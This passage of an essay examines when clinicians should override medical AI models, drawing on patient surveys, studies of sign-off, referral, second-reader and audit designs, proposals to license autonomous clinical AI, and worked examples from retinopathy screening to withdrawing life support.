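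A clinician has a good reason to override a model when she can name a relevant fact it did not have. A radiologist looking at the same scan as the model usually can't name one. Even when a clinician can, it may be better to give the fact to the model than to discard the output. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a breast cancer system that first estimates features such as the tumour's stage and grade, then bases its treatment recommendation on them. If the system estimates grade 1 but the pathologist found grade 2, the oncologist corrects the grade and the recommendation updates.

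### Patients the accuracy figure does not describe

A model can be accurate on average but perform poorly for some groups of patients. Colliver and colleagues cite skin lesion classifiers, often trained mostly on light skin, that do worse on darker skin and on rare lesions. They also cite models for sorting X-rays that may give too little priority to cases from certain hospitals or social groups. A dermatologist whose patient has dark skin therefore has reason to distrust a classifier's good overall score.

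But the dermatologist may be less accurate with that patient too. Doubts about the model justify following her only if she is likely to do better, and often nobody has checked. Emanuel admits to Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and he wants studies to find out. If a hospital learns that a model fails a particular group, it should stop using the model for them rather than rely on each dermatologist to override it at the right moment. Until somebody has measured how accurate both the model and the dermatologist are with such patients, the model's average record is not enough to justify overruling her.

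Better evidence would weaken this reason, just as better inputs would weaken the previous one. If a model's diagnoses were always correct, overriding one because the clinician knew more, or because the patient was unusual, would always be a mistake. Any remaining case for human authority would have to rest on the patient's values, on the need for someone to answer for the decision, or on a claim to have a human decide.

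### What the patient wants from treatment

NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, an article by a doctor who studies medical decision-making, describes two hypothetical 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás. Each has just learned that he has a slow-growing cancer confined to the prostate. Surgery or radiation might leave him incontinent or affect his sex life. The usual alternative is to monitor the tumour, which means living with an untreated cancer. Marcus and Tomás could reasonably choose differently even if they knew from a perfect model exactly what would follow from each option.

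Values can also affect what to do about an uncertain diagnosis. Let *p* be the chance of cancer, and suppose a patient thinks a missed cancer would be *k* times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The biopsy is worth having if *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means:

*p* > 1/(*k* + 1)

Two patients can both accept a model's estimate of a 12% chance and still disagree about the biopsy. A patient whose *k* is 10 should have it, because her threshold is about 9%, while a patient who dreads the procedure and whose *k* is 4 should decline, because hers is 20%. A model that outputs only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" has already applied a threshold that somebody else chose, so a clinician may be right to depart from its recommendation for a particular patient.

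None of this justifies changing the diagnosis. A doctor who told Marcus that his tumour was harmless, because Marcus would rather not have treatment, would be deceiving him.

Even if a decision depends on the patient's values, that does not mean the clinician should make it, because a model could ask the patient about those values. OpenAI's o1-preview has already outscored physicians on written treatment cases, so doctors may not always be better at weighing the options. Wachter answers that doctors do more for patients than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will continue to value this. He compares them to doormen in expensive buildings, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints.

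Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone. They prefer a comparison with driving, where humans, even with automatic safety features, kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. That comparison suits diagnosis better than treatment, because the passenger in a driverless car still chooses the destination. A doctor can accept a model's diagnosis without changing it and still help Marcus decide what to do about it, so patients can keep most of what Wachter values without giving up accuracy.

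### Someone to answer for the decision

A patient cannot demand an apology from a model or have it struck off the medical register. Many people therefore conclude that a human must decide, so that someone can answer for the result.

As critics of the professional guidance complain, the person held responsible may have had little control. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the law scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to leave the physician "holding the bag" when the AI goes wrong after being right the last 20 times. Giving physicians real authority would make the blame fairer, but patients would be harmed if physicians used that authority to reject correct diagnoses.

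A doctor can be accountable for how she acts on a model's diagnosis without having the power to replace it with her own. Surgeons, for example, are accountable for operating even when they rely on laboratory results they could not have produced or checked themselves. If the model were always right, a doctor who overrode its diagnosis to make the decision her own would also be accountable for a misdiagnosis.

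Even for treatment, accountability requires a person with enough control to deserve the responsibility, but that person need not control every decision. In the insulin trial, a named physician could have answered for the programme, set its limits and stopped it when something went wrong, without approving each dose.

### Do patients have a claim to a human decision?

Few Americans want AI to decide alone. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June.

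| Task | Open to AI alone | Open to AI if a human does a final review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |

*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults. For medical images, 53% were comfortable with AI doing the review if a doctor could override it, 52% with a doctor deciding with some help from AI, and only 13% with no doctor involved. Patients seem to care much more about whether a doctor can step in than about whether the doctor or the AI decides first. Doctors underestimate how willing patients are to accept AI decisions that a doctor can override. About 56% of patients accepted this arrangement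 for diagnosis or treatment, but only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would.

Colliver and colleagues surveyed 475 people in the UK, 85% of them current or former cancer patients, and 84% also said that AI would be more acceptable if they were assured that professionals would stay involved. The share comfortable with AI-assisted diagnosis ranged from 32% among people who said they did not understand AI in cancer care to 93% among those who said they understood it well. Colliver and colleagues hope that education will build trust. It might, though people who already like AI may also be more inclined to learn about it. Familiarity has not made everyone in the United States open to AI in their care. SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* reports that 42% were open to it in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024.

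These answers are less decisive than they look, because Pew offered people "a final review" without saying that it might make the result less accurate. Someone who assumes that a doctor's check can only help will want one, but might change her mind if she learned that it would add errors.

Competent patients may refuse treatment that would help them, so a woman who wants only a radiologist to read her mammogram can reasonably accept a higher risk of a missed cancer. But her preference doesn't justify denying the more accurate reading to another patient who wants it. A general rule such as California's AB 1979, which bars hospitals from letting AI perform licensed clinical functions alone, therefore needs some other justification.

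#### Rights to know, to refuse and to a second opinion

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, proposes that patients have a right to know when AI becomes a meaningful participant in their diagnosis. Under *Canterbury v. Spence*, a leading American case on consent, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already treat the identity of the decision-maker as important when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading, and the note extends this principle to AI. The proposed right would not entitle patients to a technical explanation, a veto over AI or "a human-only pathway".

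In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 81% of respondents said a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans. Only 16% said their providers had ever used AI, and 46% were not sure. But 63% also wanted more say over its use, which disclosure alone would not give them. If the provider offers no alternative, a patient who learns that AI analysed her scan can only accept it or go elsewhere.

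The World Medical Association goes further and would let patients ask for a human-only assessment where feasible. This respects the woman who wants only a radiologist, provided someone tells her how much accuracy she would give up. Human-only assessments also take up clinicians' time that other patients may need, and they depend on radiologists keeping up their unaided skills. The "where feasible" condition may therefore exclude many hospitals.

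A right to a second opinion would take less of clinicians' time, because they would look again only when a patient asked. In the earlier example of a radiologist and a more accurate model, the model was right in seven of every nine disagreements. Letting the radiologist automatically overrule the model would therefore harm more patients than it helped. When the two disagree and another test can settle the question, the patient should have that test. The same right could also let a patient who doubts her doctor ask for a model's opinion.

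### What insisting on a human can cost

Emanuel and Baker-Butler, replying to Wachter, say that American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that geriatric specialists consider inappropriate. These figures show that ordinary care is not a safe default, though they do not show how much of the harm AI would prevent.

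The patients whom human authority harms are hard to identify. Suppose clinicians are wrong in 5% of 10,000 decisions and a model would be wrong in 4%. Leaving the decisions to clinicians causes 100 extra errors, each of which will look like an ordinary medical mistake. If a hospital used the model instead, there would be fewer errors, but all 400 would look like the model's fault. Emanuel told Southwick that people tend to be "more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". If that is only because they are used to deaths caused by humans, it is a poor reason to accept more deaths. Anyone who insists on a human decision should be able to say what those 100 patients gain from it.

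In an Atlantic essay quoted in The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), Emanuel warns that caution "could hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health". The Blaze article, written by a physician, replies that no study Emanuel cites is a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical end points. That standard is too strict, since there is no placebo for a doctor. It would be fairer to ask for randomised trials that follow patients' health, as MASAI did for breast screening, but Emanuel's essay cites very few of them.

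Accuracy matters most to people who cannot easily see a doctor. Gallup estimates that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27% of recent users in the same survey said they did not want to pay for a visit and 14% said they could not. The survey does not show whether skipping the visit hurt them. But requiring a clinician to approve every answer protects only people who can see and afford one.

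In *A Giant Leap*, Wachter predicts that AI-aided physicians will be medicine's top tier and AI alone its "economy class". If he is right about quality, poorer patients will get worse care, but if Emanuel is right, they will get the more accurate decisions while richer patients pay extra for a human. Neither thinks a shortage of doctors excuses weak regulation. Axios reports that they and Alon Bergman have called for a licensing system for autonomous AI like the one for doctors.

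### Is AI held to a double standard?

Supporters of accurate but opaque models also complain that critics demand explanations from AI that they do not demand from doctors. An experienced doctor recognises a familiar illness "almost without thinking", as NDTV puts it. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* observes that consent law assumes a diagnosis comes from a human mind whose reasoning is "at least in principle communicable". Hatherley and colleagues point out that experts' accounts of their reasoning often do not match how they reached their judgments. If patients accept a doctor's diagnosis despite this, it seems unfair, and perhaps deadly, to reject a better one from a model because its reasoning is also opaque.

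One argument for requiring models to explain themselves is that a patient can question a doctor, who may change her mind. This distinguishes doctors from mammography models, but not from language models, which can also respond to questions and new facts. A second argument is that a doctor's blind spot affects only her own patients, whereas a model may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. That important difference is a reason to test models more thoroughly, but it does not show that they must explain themselves.

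When an oncologist says she recommends chemotherapy because of the tumour's stage and grade, she may not be describing how she reached that decision, but she is giving reasons that a colleague can check against the pathology report. Colliver and colleagues ask that AI meet "the same standards of justification and auditability as human experts", which is fair if justification means giving reasons that others can check. A model can do this without revealing its inner workings, but it must point to findings that support its recommendation.

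Models and doctors should also be treated equally when it comes to accuracy. A model's maker has to declare how often the model is wrong, but hardly any patient could find out how often her doctor is wrong.

An equal standard does not settle what to do when a model is right and nobody can see why, as when it correctly marks early mammograms on which radiologists found little or nothing. Human experts also make judgments they cannot explain. If an experienced nurse says that a patient "just looks wrong", a sensible doctor examines the patient again or orders a test rather than operating. Doctors should take the output of a model with a good record on such cases at least as seriously. Unexplained output from such a model can justify another scan, even if the doctor dismissed the first one, but removing a breast requires much stronger grounds.

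## How can a health service decide which decisions a clinician must make?

A hospital can't debate human authority again for every patient, so before it switches a model on, it has to decide which outputs take effect automatically, which ones a clinician reviews, and what happens when the clinician disagrees with the model. The default is usually sign-off, in which a clinician approves each output before anyone acts on it. The BMJ and The Lancet both published criticisms of this default in May and June 2026.

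### The case against routine sign-off

*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ essay by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), opens with an endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She thinks a nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it is much more work, because she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. She may also be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

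Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that sign-off rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch a complex system's errors. This criticism applies to any hospital that adopts sign-off without asking whether its staff can do both. The FDA has authorised devices that give results without a clinician, and the EU's AI Act does not require review of every output, so the paper is too sweeping when it says that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve outputs first.

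In *Who's really in the loop?* (The Lancet, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call human-in-the-loop oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than protection. They give the familiar reason that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning outputs. They also describe harms that no single reviewer would see. AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and some of its errors fall on people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic minority.

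More time per case would not help clinicians catch those errors. Suppose a model misses 15% of cancers in such a group and 5% in everyone else. A doctor who sees two of these cancers a year will never notice the difference, but someone analysing several years of records from many hospitals might. Abulibdeh and colleagues want community-owned bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems, which could act on such a pattern if they had the data. They would also treat AI as one input to a clinical discussion and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

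Some review by clinicians is symbolic, but not all of it. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists slightly improved on the answers they were shown.

The law professor W. Nicholson Price wants to shrink the clinician's role. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), his article, says that regulators and hospitals can do some of the work of governing AI, but that much is left to individual providers, who are poorly prepared for it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he would give clinicians clear, limited tasks for now and later have regulators evaluate AI as a tool that works independently.

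### Four conditions for real oversight

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) ask what a reviewer needs in order to protect patients. Duke Health's *Comment* lists their four conditions:

- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- practical ability to intervene.

Clinicians can know a system without knowing the reasons for each output. For tools that read images, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* says clinicians should know the tool's validated performance, its known failure modes and the make-up of its training population. A hospital can provide this information even for an opaque model, if someone has measured it.

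A health service can test the condition about time mostly with arithmetic. If a proper check takes three minutes and a doctor receives 200 outputs a day, she needs ten hours for the checks alone.

A clinician can have authority without the practical ability to use it, or the reverse. A nurse may have permission to stop an order but no way to cancel it in the software, while a doctor may be able to cancel orders but have a manager who tracks how often she does. A signature is poor evidence of either authority or ability. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* says that a required signature documents a checkpoint without showing that the signer had any meaningful authority.

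*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same reviewer may also be able to check some parts of an AI's output and not others. A doctor can compare the drug list in an AI-written discharge summary with the prescription chart, but she can't easily tell whether the summary leaves out something a nurse noticed at the bedside a week earlier. Atiku and colleagues developed this idea from 64 Reddit threads, many of them about discharging patients without AI, so it is a hypothesis to test in hospitals. They also found accounts of people who couldn't make the final decision but whose checks still worked because they could take a problem to someone who could. Adam Hart was in that position in Henderson, where his refusal to give fluids reached a physician.

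A clinician can meet all four conditions and still make decisions worse by overriding too many of the model's correct answers. The conditions are therefore a minimum for counting her review as a safeguard, and the hospital still has to measure whether it helps. Liu and Liu propose that institutions specify who reviews, when, with what information and authority, and how staff record the review. A written specification would at least show when a reviewer has no time or authority.

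### Alternatives to approving every output

#### Referring uncertain cases

A model that produces a score can have two cut-offs, so that it acts alone on very high and very low scores and sends the cases in between to a clinician. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a similar design for prostate MRI, in which the software rules out some cases by itself and sends uncertain ones for manual review.

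Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 35 of those errors are among the 200 cases it is least sure about. If a clinician takes over those 200 and gets 85% right, she will make 30 errors. With the model's 15 errors in the other 800 cases, the total is 45, slightly fewer than 50. If she gets only 80% right, the total rises to 55. To reduce errors, she has to beat the model's 82.5% accuracy on the referred cases, and her accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence that she will.

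Referral also gives the clinician good reason to pay close attention. AHRQ, the American agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model is rarely wrong. In this example, the model would have been wrong in about one in six of the cases she receives.

The weakness is that nobody reviews the 15 confident errors. These may well include patients unlike those in the training data, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong outputs for such patients. In the prostate design, staff can also send a case to a radiologist if the image is poor or the output doesn't seem to match the scan. That helps if the person looking at the scan can recognise a mismatch.

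#### A second clinician for disagreements

A hospital can instead have a clinician and a model judge each case separately, and call in a second clinician when they differ. In the earlier example, the model is right 95% of the time, the radiologist is right 90% of the time, and they disagree in 9% of cases. Out of 1,000 scans, the second radiologist sees 90. In another 30, the model and the first radiologist give the same wrong answer, so nobody looks again.

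The first radiologist alone would make 100 errors, and almost any second opinion improves on that. Improving on the model alone is much harder because it makes only 50 errors. To do so, the second radiologist has to settle more than 70 of the 90 disagreements correctly. Her colleague was right in only 20 of them, and if she has the same training and habits, she will tend to side with that colleague. She should at least not know which answer came from the model.

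The arrangement also needs two clinicians, so many small hospitals can't use it at night. If the first clinician sees the model's answer before giving her own, she can avoid the procedure by agreeing with the model.

#### Auditing a sample

Under an audit, outputs take effect immediately and staff check some of them later. This costs little and can reveal patterns that a reviewer of single cases would miss, but it finds errors too late to protect the patients affected. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* classifies expert scoring after the event as validation, not real-time oversight.

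Audits are also slow to detect a decline in a model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital checks 100 cases a month, the model is normally wrong in 5% of cases, and the hospital investigates whenever it finds ten or more errors. Chance alone will trigger a needless investigation about one month in 35. If the error rate doubles to 10%, each month's audit has a just over 50% chance of detecting the change, and the model may have assessed several hundred or several thousand patients by then. A larger sample would detect the decline sooner but cost more. Checking whether an auditor would have agreed with the model is also a poor substitute for finding out what happened to the patient.

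#### Licensing an AI for a defined scope

The most ambitious alternative would treat software somewhat like a doctor, by licensing it. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked whether it was time to license AI. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) propose licensing systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

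In an interview with Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman describes how licensing an AI might work at a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians at the centre would then supervise its work and review a set number of its cases. After that, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two, subject to continuous monitoring, and the AI would hand over anything serious or outside its scope.

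Bergman argues for going beyond sign-off because AI that only assists clinicians can never provide more care than the available clinicians can supervise. This limit matters where patients wait weeks for an appointment. But a centre that has lost its doctors has few people to take over serious cases or supervise the trial period. The test of 31 language models on requests for specialist advice also showed that exam marks are a weak guide to safety.

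The scheme also needs a new federal law, because without one a licence could not override a state law that reserves clinical work for humans. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, and to make its certificates binding on the states.

### Five questions for a service to ask

Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) suggest that asking how a team of humans and AI can make decisions safely is a better starting point than asking how to put a human in the loop. The five questions below draw on the research and proposals discussed so far, and no regulator or professional body has adopted them as a test.

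1. How good is the local evidence? The service needs the model's accuracy on its own patients, and ideally a comparison of the model alone with clinicians using it.
2. Does the clinician hold independent information? She may have examined the patient, or she may only be looking at the same image as the model.
3. How grave are the errors, and can anyone reverse them? Both kinds of error count, including the harm of doing nothing.
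4. Do the patient's values settle the choice? If so, greater accuracy cannot settle it.
5. Does the reviewer meet the four conditions?

If the answer to the fourth question is yes, the patient should decide with a clinician's help, however accurate the model is. Otherwise, the answers to the first two questions indicate whether review is likely to improve the result, and the answer to the third indicates how sure the service should be before it removes the clinician. A reviewer who fails the four conditions is not a safeguard, but the model may still be unsafe to act alone. The service can supply what the reviewer lacks, choose another arrangement or leave the model switched off.

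Other schemes sort tools mainly by risk. *Risk stratified governance for clinical LLM use* describes four tiers for language models. The lowest tier requires local controls and human sign-off. The highest excludes tools from routine care unless they have strong regulatory approval, safety evidence, consent structures and human override. The highest tier is sensible, but sign-off for low-risk tasks is harder to defend because it takes up clinicians' time where errors do the least harm.

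The five questions lead to different arrangements for the following four decisions.

| | Retinopathy screening | Sepsis alert | Thyroid nodule | Withdrawing life support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local evidence | Easy to collect | Often poor | Scarce for disagreements | Distorted by earlier withdrawals |
| Clinician's independent information | Little | The patient's condition and history | What she sees as she moves the probe | Examinations, scans, talks with the family |
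| Errors | Delayed treatment, or a needless appointment | Possible death either way | Delayed diagnosis, or a needless biopsy | Death, or prolonged unwanted treatment |
| Do values settle it? | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | Largely |
| Condition most at risk | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Knowledge |

#### Retinopathy screening

A primary care clinic wants software to decide which patients with diabetes need an eye specialist. Suppose it has tested an authorised system with its own camera and patients, and the results match those of the 2018 trial. The staff who take the photographs can't interpret them, so their approval would add nothing. The software should decide alone, within its authorised use. The clinic should refer anyone with symptoms, whatever the software decides, and have a specialist audit a sample of the patients the software cleared.

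The law may forbid this. California's AB 1979 would forbid it if this screening counts as a function reserved for licensed people, unless the FDA's authorisation overrides state law. In the EU, telling a patient to come back in a year instead of referring them to a specialist might count as a significant automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The clinic would then need the patient's explicit consent or a specific law authorising the decision. If it relied on consent, patients would have to be free to refuse, so the clinic would need another way to screen those who did.

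Having a doctor sign every result without looking would not help patients, and it would not get the clinic around Article 22 either.

#### A sepsis alert with minutes to act

The nurse has time to look at the patient but not to investigate why the alert fired, so the hospital should ask her to check only the patient.

A health service can also separate the actions that follow an alert by how much harm they could do. A sepsis alert could always trigger a blood test and a call to a physician, under a standing order that physicians have approved. Fluids would wait until someone at the bedside had checked the patient against a short list of dangers, such as kidney or heart failure. If Epic's original model had triggered fluids automatically in Michigan, about seven patients without sepsis would have received them for every one with it. A much better model would reduce that number, but it could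 still miss a dialysis catheter that nobody had recorded. The hospital should be just as careful about missed cases, and must leave staff free to treat patients for whom no alert has fired.

In a life-threatening emergency, asking the patient about the AI first could do more harm than good. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* allows exceptions to disclosure and choice in such emergencies.

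No law discussed here forbids this arrangement. A protocol that gave staff no choice, as the one in Henderson may have, would be harder to reconcile with California's new duty to preserve independent judgment or the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

#### The thyroid nodule

The endocrinologist in The BMJ's example can move the probe to see the nodule from several angles, which gives her information the tool may lack. But she may also be wrong. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on AI in thyroid ultrasound, says diagnostic performance varies greatly with the operator's experience and scanning technique. If the tool reads the images she captures, poor technique would make the tool's answer less reliable too.

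There is usually time for a colleague to examine the nodule without knowing what the tool or the endocrinologist concluded. If the colleague also sees a simple cyst, the endocrinologist can reasonably leave it alone and repeat the scan later. If doubt remains, the most useful figure is how often nodules turn out to be cancer when the tool flags them and a clinician calls them benign. A hospital can learn this only by following up the nodules it does not biopsy.

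Suppose the chance of cancer is 4%. By the formula used earlier, a biopsy is worth having if the patient thinks a missed cancer would be more than 24 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the chance is 20%, the biopsy is worth having if the patient thinks a missed cancer would be more than four times as bad. Neither the tool nor the endocrinologist can determine how much worse the patient would find a missed cancer, so the patient should choose between a biopsy and another scan.

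The law allows this, but fear of a lawsuit and the Federation of State Medical Boards' guidance on overrides push the endocrinologist towards the biopsy. A hospital that wants honest disagreement should make overriding as easy to record as agreeing, and write down its second-opinion procedure so that the endocrinologist can cite it.

#### Withdrawing life support after a prognosis

When a model predicts that an unconscious patient in intensive care has almost no chance of recovery, its past record may overstate its accuracy. Suppose it has made the same prediction about 100 patients, ten of whom would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors withdrew life support from all 100 and they all died, the hospital's records would show 100 correct predictions. Useful evidence of the model's accuracy has to come from patients whose treatment continued regardless of the prediction. Doctors'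 own predictions are distorted in the same way, so their experience is not a reliable standard for judging the model either.

The team has more time here than with sepsis, and can often wait some days and examine the patient again. A second doctor can make a prognosis before seeing the model's. Silent deployment, in which the treating team doesn't see the score, would keep the score from influencing the outcome it predicts, though doctors' own pessimism still could.

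Even a perfect prognosis would not settle the decision, because some patients would accept severe disability in order to live and others have told their families that they would not. The model's estimate should inform the discussion, but the decision should follow what the patient wanted, as far as anyone can establish it. A more accurate model would not help relatives and doctors who disagree about the patient's wishes, because the difficulty is then who gets to decide, as *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* notes.

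The law supports a human decision here. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which is not binding, says that life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems. The GDPR would require a patient's explicit consent for a solely automated decision unless a specific law allowed it. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so a hospital in the EU would need such a law to let a model decide. California's AB 1979 would forbid letting a model decide. But in many places a valid advance refusal of treatment binds the doctor, even if she and the model both expect the patient to recover.
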